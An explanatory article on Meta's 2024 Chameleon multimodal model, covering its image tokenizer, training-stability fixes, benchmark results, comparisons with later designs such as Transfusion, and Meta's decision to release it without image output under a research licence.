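# Meta Chameleon: a 2024 model for text and images, released without image output

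## How Chameleon handles text and images in one model

Chameleon is a family of AI models that work with both text and images. FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), a research group at Meta, described the family in May 2024 and trained models with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Given a document that mixes text and images in any order, a Chameleon model can continue it with text, images or both, but the versions Meta released that June produce only text.

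Chameleon is a language model, so it takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. In a language model, each token comes from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, and usually stands for a word or part of a word. FAIR extended Chameleon's vocabulary with tokens that stand for patches of an image. An image can then appear as a sequence of tokens within the text, and one network handles both. Documents that combine text and images this way are called "mixed-modal". A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or sound.

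### Late and early fusion

Before Chameleon, developers usually built models that accept pictures out of parts they already had. They took an image encoder (a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers), took a language model, and trained a small connecting layer between the two. This is late fusion, which VentureBeat, reporting on Chameleon in May 2024, described as the popular method. Early fusion instead trains one network from the start on text and images in a shared sequence. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, write the two designs roughly like this:

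```
late fusion:   output = G( LLM( P₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Pₙ(Eₙ(mₙ)) ) )
early fusion:  output = Transformer( T(m₁) ∪ … ∪ T(mₙ) )
```

In the first line, each input m passes through its own encoder E and connecting layer P before reaching the language model (LLM), and any pictures are produced by an extra part G at the end. In the second, a tokenizer T turns every input into tokens, and a single transformer, the standard network design behind language models, handles the remaining steps.

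Late fusion takes little compute to train. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) gives the example of MiniGPT-4, whose developers trained only one linear layer between a ready-made image encoder and language model. The main round of training took about ten hours on four Nvidia A100 data-centre chips. An and colleagues see a drawback in the frozen encoder, which cannot adapt to the language model. Generating images is also awkward. MiniGPT-5, the successor to MiniGPT-4, has to pass its output to Stable Diffusion, a separate image generator.

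In 2023, FAIR had already built a model that handled both text and images as tokens, called CM3leon (pronounced "chameleon"). Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Autoregressive Multi-Modal Models*, turned each 256 × 256 image into 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, used another 56,320 tokens for text, and added a special token to mark the switch between the two. They trained the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, on 2.4 trillion tokens. But their data contained only about 3 billion text tokens, so CM3leon is more an image generator that can also write captions and answer questions than a general language model. Chameleon was trained on trillions of text tokens. Its objective is also simpler, because it only predicts the next token, whereas CM3leon's training cut pieces out of each example and moved them to the end for the model to fill in.

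### One image, step by step

Hugging Face's *Chameleon* (2024), the documentation for a software library that runs the released models, describes the first two steps in preparing an image, which happen before any neural network processes it. Given a widescreen photograph of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, the software shrinks it until its shorter side is 512 pixels, which makes it about 910 × 512. It then keeps only the central 512 × 512 square, cutting off about 44% of the photograph.

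Next comes the image tokenizer, a separately trained network. Its encoder reduces the square to a grid of 32 × 32 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels and holds a vector z of 256 numbers. The tokenizer compares z with the 8,192 entries of its codebook, a fixed list of vectors e of the same length, and keeps only the position k of the nearest one:

```
k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖
```

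The picture is now a sequence of 1,024 whole numbers. To reconstruct it, a decoder looks up the codebook entry for each number and builds pixels from the resulting grid.

Developers train the encoder, codebook and decoder of such a tokenizer together. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* explains that the training rewards decoded pictures that resemble the originals, with an added term that pulls the encoder's vectors and the codebook entries towards each other. For Chameleon, FAIR trained a new tokenizer from scratch on licensed images. The design penalises errors in faces and other salient objects more heavily, and FAIR doubled the share of training images with faces. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) notes that this may skew the tokenizer's performance on everything else. The tokenizer must also compress images more than CM3leon's did, because it represents four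 times as many pixels with the same 1,024 tokens.

The 1,024 numbers then take the picture's place in the document, with marker tokens around them and text before or after. Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *MoMa*, a follow-up from the same group at Meta, give the size of the whole vocabulary as 65,536 entries, including the 8,192 for images. Image tokens are therefore exactly one eighth of the list. From this point on the transformer has a single sequence x and a single task, which is to assign it a probability one token at a time:

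```
p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t)
```

Here x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. At each position the network assigns probabilities to all 65,536 vocabulary entries, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next. The formula is the same for text and image tokens. The model is therefore trained to describe images when the caption follows the image, and to generate them when the caption comes first.

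To produce a picture, the full model generates 1,024 image tokens one after another, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into pixels. In *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, Lee, Golden and colleagues (2024) timed Meta's own models on an A100. One picture took about 160 seconds before they optimised the software, compared with about 3 seconds for a 30-token caption. Images are slow partly because Chameleon runs twice for every image token, once with the prompt and once without, and uses the difference between the two predictions to make the picture match the prompt more closely.

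According to VentureBeat, Chameleon's researchers considered Google's Gemini the most similar model because it also uses early fusion with tokens. They said that Gemini relies on separate image decoders to generate images, while Chameleon both processes and generates tokens end to end. This is Meta's description of a competitor's system, and it slightly overstates the difference. Chameleon's transformer handles tokens end to end, but the model also needs a separate network, the tokenizer's decoder, to turn image tokens into pixels.

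### What fits into 1,024 tokens

Each image token carries 13 bits, since 8,192 is 2¹³. A whole picture takes 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits, or 1,664 bytes. The raw pixels, at three bytes each, take 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 bytes, about 473 times as much. Comparing with raw pixels exaggerates the reduction, because neighbouring pixels largely repeat each other and an ordinary JPEG file is also much smaller than the raw pixels. Still, the tokens have to represent the whole photograph in the space of about 280 words of plain English.

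This is a problem for small print. Suppose a label in the picture has letters 8 pixels high and 8 wide, so that four fall into one cell. Four lower-case letters can form 26⁴ = 456,976 combinations, but the codebook has only 8,192 entries for letters, skin, grass and brickwork together. The encoder and decoder also draw on neighbouring cells, which helps somewhat, but those cells must also encode their own letters. An and colleagues argue that squeezing an image into a limited set of codes permanently discards low-level features that fine-grained tasks depend on. The language model cannot recover these features by reasoning, because it never receives the pixels.

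Sequence length is the other limit. The released models handle at most 4,096 tokens at once, and each image takes 1,024. The practical limit is three images, because four would leave no room for a question about them. In Lee and colleagues' captioning tests, a single image with its surrounding tokens came to 1,030.

### Why training was unstable

Apart from its image tokens, Chameleon largely follows the design of Llama 2, Meta's text-only language model of 2023. That design had to be changed to train on mixed text and images. An and colleagues report that in Meta's experiments, training without one particular modification diverged about 20% of the way through, meaning that the error stopped falling and the run failed.

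Chameleon's text and image tokens share one vocabulary and one softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The two kinds of token behave very differently. After "the United" only a few words are likely, while the next patch of a hedge could plausibly be any of hundreds of image tokens. An and colleagues argue that the two kinds compete because they share all the network's weights, and that over a long training run this can make the numbers inside the network grow exponentially until the training signal breaks down.

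Growth of this kind does particular damage in attention, the step in which each position in the sequence gathers information from earlier ones. Every position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another's key decides how much of the second position's value the first one takes in. For matrices Q, K and V of such vectors, each with d entries, the standard formula is

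```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( Q Kᵀ / √d ) V
```

The dot product of a query and a key grows with the length of both vectors, even if their directions stay the same. If two earlier positions score 2 and 1, the softmax gives them 73% and 27% of the attention. If every query and key becomes three times as long, the scores become 18 and 9, and the first position gets 99.99%. When attention is almost all-or-nothing like this, small adjustments to the model's parameters hardly change its output, so the gradients used in training become very small.

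The modification that Chameleon could not do without is query-key normalisation:

```
Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( LN(Q) LN(K)ᵀ / √d ) V
```

LN is layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and offset. A longer query or key therefore no longer has more influence. The settings in Hugging Face's documentation, which approximate the 7B model, have 4,096 numbers per position split over 32 attention heads, so d is 128. Without the learned scale and offset, each normalised vector would have length √128, and no score could exceed √128, or about 11.3.

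FAIR also moved the layer normalisation that surrounds each block of the network. In Llama 2 a block F normalises its input and adds its output to the running signal h. The changed version normalises the output:

```
Llama 2:   h_new = h + F( LN(h) )
changed:   h_new = h + LN( F(h) )
```

The second form limits how much each block adds, which the first does not, so the signal can grow only gradually from layer to layer. Hugging Face lists the second form as an option that is off by default, which suggests that the 7B model doesn't use it and that it mattered mainly for the 34B version.

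A third change limits drift in the scores that go into the final softmax, over the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to all 65,536 scores leaves every probability unchanged, so ordinary training does not stop the scores from drifting upwards together. FAIR added a small penalty, 10⁻⁵ · log² Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores. Upward drift increases Z, so the penalty restrains it.

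It is less certain how far competition between text and images explains the instability. *Switti* (2024), a text-to-image transformer, predicts only image tokens, yet its large training runs also diverged. The size of the signal in its last block climbed to around 10¹⁶. Extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward block reduced the growth there too, as did higher numerical precision in the output layer. Runaway growth can evidently occur with only one modality, though mixing two may well make it worse.

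For *Transfusion*, another Meta project, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained small models with Chameleon's recipe. Their preliminary runs without the stability changes were also unstable. They then measured how much the changes worsened performance on text alone, starting from the Llama 2 recipe. The table below shows perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

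| Recipe (0.76 billion parameters) | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on Llama 2's test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.1 | 53.7% |
| with stability changes | 11.0 | 51.9% |
| with stability changes and image tokens | 11.8 | 48.9% |

More than a third of the lost accuracy appears before the model is trained on any images. Some of that loss may only reflect slower progress within a fixed training budget, because the stability package includes a lower learning rate. Zhou and colleagues guess that the rest occurs either because text and image tokens compete in the output or because predicting image tokens uses up capacity that text could have had.

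Later work at Meta shared fewer parameters between text and images. Lin and colleagues kept Chameleon's shared attention but gave text and image tokens separate sets of feed-forward blocks. With 1.4 billion parameters active per token, their model matched the training loss of a standard one with 3.7 times less computation overall, 2.6 times less for text and 5.2 times less for images. Much of the overall reduction comes from having several blocks to choose from, since a version with eight blocks open to both modalities already used 3 times less computation. The benefit of separating the blocks is clearer for images, where that version used only 2.8 times less. *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024), which also separates weights by modality, found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chameleon setting, where its model needed 45.5% of the usual training steps overall and 34.8% for images.

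### Data and compute

VentureBeat and Techzine's *Meta takes on Gemini and GPT-4o with ‘early fusion’ LLM Chameleon* both repeat Meta's own figures for Chameleon's training: two stages, a dataset of 4.4 trillion tokens, and more than 5 million hours of A100 time for the two model sizes. The dataset combined plain text, image-text pairs, and documents in which text and images alternate. Five million hours is about seven months on a thousand chips. MiniGPT-4's connecting layer took around 40 chip-hours in its main training round, but that figure excludes the time spent training the ready-made parts it connects.

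Other accounts, including Lin and colleagues and The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images*, give a total of about 10 trillion tokens. The two numbers are consistent if training went through the 4.4-trillion-token dataset more than once. Zhou and colleagues list 6 trillion text tokens and 3.5 billion images for the 7B model. At 1,024 tokens per image, the images add about 3.6 trillion tokens, for a total of 9.6 trillion, or a little over two passes through the dataset.

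The chip-hours are consistent with training each model on 9.6 trillion tokens, which is more than a single pass through the data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. For both models together, that comes to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 42% of what A100s could theoretically do in 5 million hours. That is a believable rate for a large training run, while a single pass would imply a poor rate of less than 20%.

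Chameleon was trained on 10 trillion tokens of text and images, which The Decoder says is five times as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Llama 3, which Meta released a month before the Chameleon paper, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Chameleon had been trained months before its paper came out, according to Armen Aghajanyan, one of its researchers at Meta, who said in May 2024 that the team had trained it five months earlier.

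## How well Chameleon performed, and how its design has fared since

In May 2024, Meta published results comparing Chameleon with systems from 2022 and 2023 that have long had successors. Meta tested the model on text alone, on captioning and answering questions about images, and on answers that mix text with images.

### Text alone

Meta compared Chameleon's performance on text with that of its own Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemini Pro. According to The Decoder, Meta claimed that the 34B version did about as well as Mixtral and Gemini Pro on common sense and reading comprehension. *L15 Chameleon*, slides by Yuchen Zhu, Rodrigo Loza and Sichen Zhu for a course at Georgia Tech, lists eight such tests, including PIQA (everyday physical common sense), ARC (school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a Wikipedia paragraph). Chameleon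 34B beat the 70B version of Llama 2 on five of the eight and was about level with Mixtral.

Zhou and colleagues list an average of 67.1% for the 7B version on seven of these tests, against 66.3% for Llama 2 7B. Random guessing would get about 37%. Chameleon was trained on three times as much text as Llama 2 (6 trillion tokens against 2 trillion) but scored less than one point higher. That fits the small-scale runs described above, in which both the stability changes and the image tokens lowered text accuracy. But scores on these tests rise slowly with extra text. Llama 2 was trained on 0.6 trillion more tokens than Llama 1 and scored only 0.2 points higher.

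### Captions and questions about pictures

Meta made a stronger claim for the second group. According to VentureBeat, Chameleon 34B outperformed Flamingo, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 at captioning images and answering questions about them, and needed far fewer worked examples in the prompt. Flamingo is a late-fusion model from DeepMind, and IDEFICS is an open reproduction of it. LLaVA-1.5 attaches a language model to the image encoder of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder gives scores.

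Later researchers have mostly worked with the 7B version and have reported weaker results. In *Modality-Specific Heads*, Kou, Jin and colleagues (2024) retrained both this version and Orthus, their own modification of Chameleon, on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data and a set of captioned images.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chameleon 7B, retrained | Orthus 7B | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | short questions about everyday photographs | 57.8 | 63.2 | 78.5 |
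| GQA | questions about objects and how they relate | 49.6 | 52.8 | 62.0 |
| POPE | whether a named object is in the picture | 77.8 | 79.6 | 85.9 |
| MMMU | college-level questions with figures | 26.7 | 28.2 | 35.4 |
| MME perception | yes-or-no questions, up to 2,000 points | 1,056.9 | 1,265.8 | 1,510.7 |

Meta's claim was about the 34B model, so these results do not refute it. Still, a gap of more than 20 points on VQAv2 is large for two models of the same size. Instruction data cannot explain the gap, because Chameleon had LLaVA-1.5's data too.

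Orthus helps to show how much of the gap comes from forcing each patch into one codebook entry. Chameleon passes on only the embedding w of the nearest entry, while Orthus gives the transformer a blend of all the embeddings, weighted by how close each entry is to the encoder's vector z:

```
h = Σ_j w_j · exp(−d(z, e_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(−d(z, e_k)/τ)
```

Here d is the distance between z and codebook entry e_j. As τ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the nearest entry and the formula gives Chameleon's original input. Kou and colleagues set τ to 1, so details that fall between two entries can still reach the transformer. In a test on understanding alone, the blend raised the VQAv2 score from 57.9 to 60.8 and the MME score from 1,064.8 to 1,244.2.

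Most of the gap with LLaVA-1.5 remained. One likely reason is that Chameleon's tokenizer was trained to reproduce pixels, while LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder was trained to match images with captions. Models that use discrete image tokens can still answer questions about images well. Emu3-Chat, an 8B model that also uses them, scores 75.1 on VQAv2 in Kou and colleagues' comparison.

### Mixed answers judged by people

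No existing benchmark covered answers that combine text and pictures, so Meta collected its own prompts. Hugging Face's *Mixed-modal and Text-only Prompts for Human Evaluation*, which reproduces Meta's notes, describes the procedure. A crowdsourcing firm asked annotators to imagine real-life situations, such as being in a kitchen, and write what they would want from a model there. Three annotators then voted on whether each prompt was clear and whether the answer should contain images. Meta dropped the prompts that failed either test, which left 1,048, of which 441 combined text and images and 607 were text only.

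Judges compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and chose the one they preferred. Meta reported a preference rate of 60.4% for Chameleon 34B against Gemini Pro and 51.6% against GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. With about a thousand prompts, chance alone can move such a rate by about 3 percentage points either way, so Chameleon clearly beat Gemini Pro, but its result against GPT-4V is consistent with a tie.

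The rivals did not return images themselves. According to the Georgia Tech slides, Meta told them to write a caption wherever an answer needed a picture, then used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 to turn each caption into an image and added the images to the answers. This put the rivals at a disadvantage because DALL-E 3 received only the caption, not the user's photograph or the other pictures in the answer. It also helped them, because DALL-E 3 is a better image generator than Chameleon. On GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, DALL-E 3 scores 0.67 and Chameleon 7B scores 0.39.

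The students asked whether anyone needs a single mixed-modal model if two separate ones do nearly as well, which is a fair question given these results. Judges also rated each answer on its own, and Gemini Pro with added pictures at least partly fulfilled the task more often than Chameleon did. Chameleon did best on brainstorming, comparisons and hypothetical questions, and worse on identification and reasoning.

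The Tom's Guide article *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* reported that the evaluation excluded charts and infographics. The slides suggest this was not deliberate. Annotators received no instructions about them, but the final set contained no prompts that require reading text in an image.

The omission probably helped Chameleon, whatever the reason for it. Heavy compression can leave a picture of a kitchen recognisable but blur the labels that make a bar chart useful. Kou and colleagues found that a retrained Chameleon scored 45 on MME's text-reading questions, while Orthus scored 70. If these scores are on MME's usual scale of 200 points per task, random yes-or-no answers would average about 75, so neither model could really read. Including a fair number of charts among the 441 prompts with images could easily have reversed the close result against GPT-4V.

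Nobody can repeat this evaluation with the released models, because they return only text. Meta published the prompts, so others can run newer systems on them. The text results are easier to check. However, Tom's Guide notes that Meta also raised the safety level for the release, so the public models may answer some prompts differently from the one the judges saw.

### Image tokens against diffusion

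Three months after the Chameleon paper, Zhou and colleagues at Meta tested its central choice directly. Transfusion also uses one transformer for text and images, but it never turns an image into tokens from a codebook. An encoder reduces the picture to a grid of continuous vectors, x₀, and the model learns to generate such grids by diffusion. During training, random noise ε obscures the grid to a varying degree:

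```
x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε
```

The factor ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t increases, so a late step is almost pure noise. The transformer sees x_t and the surrounding text, c, and has to estimate the noise. Zhou and colleagues add the squared error of this estimate to the ordinary loss for text:

```
loss = loss_text + 5 · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²
```

The model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it in each of 250 steps. Each step refines all the patches at once, whereas Chameleon generates tokens one at a time without revising earlier ones.

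Zhou and colleagues trained models of five sizes with each recipe, on half text and half images. They matched the image encoders in data, compute and architecture, so the codebook was the only difference between them. The largest models had 7 billion parameters and were trained on 0.5 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Chameleon recipe | Transfusion | Compute Transfusion needs to match Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
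| FID, realism of pictures (lower is better) | 29.6 | 16.8 | 2.9% |
| CLIP score, match between picture and prompt | 24.3 | 25.5 | 31.9% |
| CIDEr, similarity of captions to human ones | 18.0 | 27.2 | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on Llama 2's test suite | 59.1% | 61.5% | 60.0% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 8.41 | 7.72 | 48.9% |

FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. The first row shows that Transfusion matched Chameleon's realism with about one thirty-fourth of the compute.

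That figure reflects more than the effect of the codebook. Transfusion lets all patches of an image attend to one another, which next-token prediction rules out. In a smaller version with 0.76 billion parameters, removing this attention between all patches worsened FID from 20.3 to 61.3. Transfusion also represents a picture in 256 positions, a quarter of what the codebook version needs, so it trains on more pictures for the same number of tokens. This second difference matters less for realism. With 1,024 positions per image, the small model's FID was 21.0, though its caption score fell from 16.0 to 12.0. The text results are more surprising, since both recipes treat text the same way. Part of the explanation is that Chameleon's stability changes, which Transfusion did without, hurt performance.

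After a longer training run, a 7.3B Transfusion model had an FID of 6.78 and a GenEval score of 0.63, compared with 26.74 and 0.39 for Chameleon 7B. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about a fifth as many as Chameleon, but its training recipe focused more on image generation and it had extra layers for encoding and decoding images.

Diffusion has a drawback for image understanding, because the model often receives noisy images when it is trained on captioning. Limiting the noise in those cases raised the 7B model's caption score from 33.7 to 35.2. Kou and colleagues designed Orthus partly to avoid this problem. Its transformer always receives clean image vectors, and a small separate network handles the diffusion at the output.

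Chameleon's weak pictures were also partly due to its training. In *X-Prompt*, Sun, Chu and colleagues (2024) kept its discrete tokens and trained it further on 500,000 attractive images with detailed new captions. Its GenEval score rose from 0.39 to 0.49, and to 0.57 when it also learned to describe images. The higher score is slightly above the 0.55 of SDXL, a popular diffusion model. Sun and colleagues still blame the tokenizer for somewhat weaker results on tasks that depend on fine detail, such as removing blur or rain.

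### Early fusion without a codebook

Transfusion dropped the image tokens but kept early fusion. Apple has done the largest study of whether early fusion itself is a good idea. For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion parameters. Their early-fusion models feed continuous image patches through a single linear layer into the transformer. Both the early- and late-fusion models return only text, so the study doesn't test image output.

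Shukor and colleagues fitted the error L of each design to the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

```
L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its dataset. With this fit, early and late fusion can be compared at the same compute C, which is roughly 6ND for early fusion. Both improved at almost exactly the same rate, with L proportional to C^−0.049, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. Early fusion was slightly ahead at small sizes, trained faster and used less memory. The best early-fusion models are also smaller, growing about 11-fold for a hundredfold increase in compute, compared with about 19-fold for late fusion.

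After fine-tuning, a 1.5B early-fusion model averaged 47.6% on visual questions, compared with 46.8% for late fusion. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs, it scored 28.1% to late fusion's 25.8%. The lead is small, but it suggests that Chameleon's trouble with small print comes from its tokenizer rather than from early fusion.

The comparison leaves out late fusion's main practical advantage, which is that it can reuse finished parts, because Apple trained every part from scratch. When Shukor and colleagues instead built one model from a ready-made language model, a model trained from scratch needed up to a trillion tokens to match it on text and mixed documents. The images were also small, at 224 × 224 pixels, and it is unclear whether the result holds for much larger models.

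A newer study, Xu's *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), is less favourable to models without an encoder. Xu also trained all models from scratch on the same data, but compared them on visual questions. Models without an encoder did worse, even when their transformer was enlarged to make up for the missing parameters. An encoder trained jointly from scratch did just as well as a ready-made one. Vision-only modules inside the early layers of the transformer worked about as well as a separate encoder.

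The two studies agree more than they first appear to. Chameleon used the same weights for every token, but Shukor and colleagues also trained early-fusion models in which each token goes to one of eight feed-forward blocks. These did better than ordinary models with the same number of active parameters, and the blocks specialised in text or images most strongly in the first and last layers. So a shared sequence seems to work well as long as some of the weights can specialise in images.

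### What later models kept

By 2025, most research models that could both interpret and generate images combined next-token prediction for text with diffusion, or a related method, for images. *Show-o2* (Xie, Yang and Shou, 2025) compares 17 such models. Chameleon, Emu3, VILA-U and TokenFlow are purely autoregressive, meaning they predict images one step at a time, like text. Transfusion, LlamaFusion, BAGEL, Mogao and Show-o2 itself are among the larger group that adds diffusion. Mogao (2025) has Chameleon's original aim of alternating text and images in its output, and can also edit images without being trained specifically to do so.

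Show-o2 uses flow matching, which replaces the gradual noising of diffusion with a straight line between noise x₀ and image x₁:

```
x_t = t · x₁ + (1 − t) · x₀        v = x₁ − x₀
```

Show-o2 learns to predict the direction v, then follows it from noise to a finished picture. The 7B version scores 48.9 on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions, compared with 31.6 for Emu3. But much of that lead may come from Qwen2.5, the strong Alibaba language model that Show-o2 starts from. Xie and colleagues started from an existing language model because the text needed to preserve language skills is prohibitively expensive to collect. They gave up both Chameleon's training from scratch and its codebook.

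Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, took less from Chameleon than the label "early fusion" suggests. Meta used the term because it trained one main network jointly on text, images and video. But images still pass through a separate vision encoder first, and the models return only text. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* gives the training size as 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 22 trillion for Llama 4 Maverick, against about 10 trillion for Chameleon. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* presented a newer model for reasoning over text and images. Meta launched its image generator the same week under a separate name, Muse Image.

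## The June 2024 release without image output, and the response

On 18 June 2024, a month after the Chameleon paper appeared, Meta (2024) announced that it was releasing "key components" of the 7B and 34B models, including the weights (parameters), so researchers could download the models and run them on their own machines. Meta had also safety-tuned both models, training them further to refuse or avoid harmful requests. The released models accept any mix of text and images but return only text.

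Meta calls the larger model 30B instead of 34B in its code repository and model card, and doesn't explain the difference in either. The repository includes code for running the models, a browser-based viewer for mixed text and images, and the evaluation prompts described above. Its list of contents doesn't mention training code or training data.

### Meta's reasons

Meta only briefly explained why it withheld image output. It wrote that it had tried to develop the models responsibly but that "risks remain". In the next sentence, it wrote that it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It hoped the released models would encourage researchers to find new ways to detect and reduce the risks of generative models.

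Meta named no specific risk. Fake photographs of real people are an obvious possibility, especially as FAIR had trained Chameleon's image tokenizer to be particularly accurate on faces, but that is a guess. A Hugging Face employee wrote that image generation was off "to prevent malicious use", and a June 2024 newsletter headed *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is powerful, inexpensive, and speedy* called text-only output a safety measure. Both are reasonable readings of the announcement, but Meta used neither wording.

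The rest of the announcement suggests that the worry was about images in particular. In the same post, Meta presented JASCO, which generates music from text, and planned to release its weights for noncommercial use. It also released AudioSeal, which watermarks AI-generated speech with a hidden signal so that software can find the artificial segments in a longer recording. Meta said it had described a watermarking approach for images in earlier releases, but it did not offer one for Chameleon.

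The release probably could not have helped much with detecting generated images, because building a detector for Chameleon's pictures requires a large number of them, and the released models return only text. Researchers could use the models to study harmful text, or how a model responds to harmful pictures in a prompt. To help with detection, Meta could have published a large collection of Chameleon's pictures with their prompts, which would have let developers test detectors without giving anyone a generator.

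On the same day, Meta published a second announcement for a wider audience, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*. It also mentions "key components" and a research-only licence. But it describes Chameleon as a model that can output any combination of text and images, suggests using it to create an entirely new scene, and does not mention that Meta had withheld this ability. People who read only this version had good reason to expect image output, and at least one developer did. In an undated message titled *Code for image generation* on the 7B model's Hugging Face page, xqwu thanked the Chameleon team and asked for example code, but the thread has no reply.

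### The licence

To download the weights from Hugging Face, users must share their contact details and accept Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024). The licence allows them to copy, modify and redistribute the models, but only for noncommercial research. The same limit applies to the models' output, so a company could not use Chameleon's captions in a product. Anyone who passes on the models, or a modified version, must do so under the same licence.

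The licence also forbids users to remove safety measures or "enable functionality disabled by Meta". Meta's acceptable use policy for Chameleon repeats the ban. Meta does not specify the functionality in either document, but image output is the obvious case. The ban limits the general permission to modify the models, so a researcher may train Chameleon to answer questions about X-rays, for example, but apparently not to generate them.

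Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the models. Users must also protect Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of Chameleon, which could become expensive for anyone who publishes a modified version that others misuse. Meta seems to have drafted the licence in a hurry. Its definition of "Chameleon" refers to the models that Meta distributes at a web address, but has an unfilled placeholder instead of the address.

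Meta used almost the same wording for later downloadable models. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to "intentionally" circumvent safety measures or enable disabled functionality. The clause is therefore not evidence of a special concern about Chameleon, although it applied unusually clearly to that model. The Llama 4 policy also withholds the licence for multimodal models from people and companies based in the European Union. Such restrictions are only contractual, because the downloaded files work the same way everywhere.

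### Reactions

There was little public reaction to the missing image output. Tom's Guide reported that the public version could only generate text. But the same article said Chameleon should easily handle prompts that call for both text and images, such as a request for an illustrated itinerary for the summer solstice. Only the unreleased version described in the paper could do this.

Tom's Guide also quoted Meta researcher Armen Aghajanyan, who had written in May that the team had "progressed significantly" since training the models. The Decoder reported that same month that he called early-fusion models the future and saw Chameleon as the start of Meta's effort to share its knowledge of them. He did not address the decision to withhold image output in either remark.

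Hugging Face added Chameleon to its Transformers software library on 17 July 2024. The documentation says the image generation module is "not released yet", which suggests that the library's developers expected Meta to release it later. It advises users to try a more concrete question if the safety-tuned model refuses to answer.

Developers' complaints are known mainly from second-hand reports. *There's Ilya!*, an issue of the automated newsletter AINews from the week of the release, summarises conversations on the chat platform Discord. Participants mentioned short answers and censorship and worried about safety and hallucination, especially with the 7B version. Some speculated about restoring image output. The summary doesn't identify the commenters and gives little detail, so it is weak evidence of how widespread these comments were. Smol AI's short descriptions of two issues from that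 week mention the new models but not the missing image output. It was also a busy week for other AI news, including the founding of Safe Superintelligence by Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and new models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In July 2024, Chern, Su and colleagues published a derivative of Chameleon that could output images, under the same licence (*ANOLE*, 2024). They warned that they had not aligned its images for safety.

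### What withholding image output could achieve

The restriction gained some time, but Anole appeared within about six weeks. Such a delay is useful if someone uses it to prepare, for example by building detectors or warning the platforms where fake pictures are likely to circulate. Meta's release gave outsiders little that would help them do this.

Withholding a capability is most effective when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once the weights are public, Meta can't change or recall other people's copies, and people can train those copies further. Safety tuning has the same weakness. Chameleon's design makes withholding harder because one network handles both text and images, although Meta's announcement refers to an "image generation model" as if it were a separate product. The developer of a late-fusion system with a separate image generator can release the rest and keep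 the generator. With Chameleon, it was much harder to separate what Meta released from what it withheld.

The licence probably had more effect on companies and universities, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. It ruled out a commercial image service based on Chameleon and gave Meta grounds to ask a website to remove a modified version. It would do little to deter anonymous users who already intend to break the law, and these users cause most of the harms people worry about from image generators, such as fraud or sexual images of real people.

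Meta's decision may also have encouraged other developers to publish part of a model and withhold the part they consider riskiest, since a prominent advocate of releasing weights had shown that this could be done. But Meta's statement that "risks remain" could apply to almost any model. Other developers could have learned more if Meta had said which risk concerned it, how it had tested for that risk, and what would have to change before it released the rest.

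### What it cost researchers

Outsiders could not check Meta's claims about Chameleon's image output, including the results of the human evaluation described above. On the day of the release, Meta also published code for measuring whether image generators depict some parts of the world worse than others. Researchers could run this code on other companies' generators but not on Chameleon, because it was released without image output.

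The omission also made it harder for outside researchers to study the design itself. Chern and colleagues wanted to know how good images from a token-based model can get compared with those from diffusion, and how to generate long documents that alternate text and images, such as textbooks and comics. Meta's own researchers could study the first question by training new models with Chameleon's recipe, as they did for Transfusion, but few university groups could afford to train a model of Chameleon's size from scratch.

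The restriction also hindered safety research. Chern and colleagues list the safety of generated images among the open questions, and Meta's safety-tuned model would have been the natural starting point for studying it. Researchers could have tested which picture requests the model refused and how easily those refusals failed. Because Meta withheld the model's image output, they had to use a derivative with no safety training for images. This is perhaps the best argument against the way Meta handled the release, since it made the safety-tuned version harder to study than the derivative.

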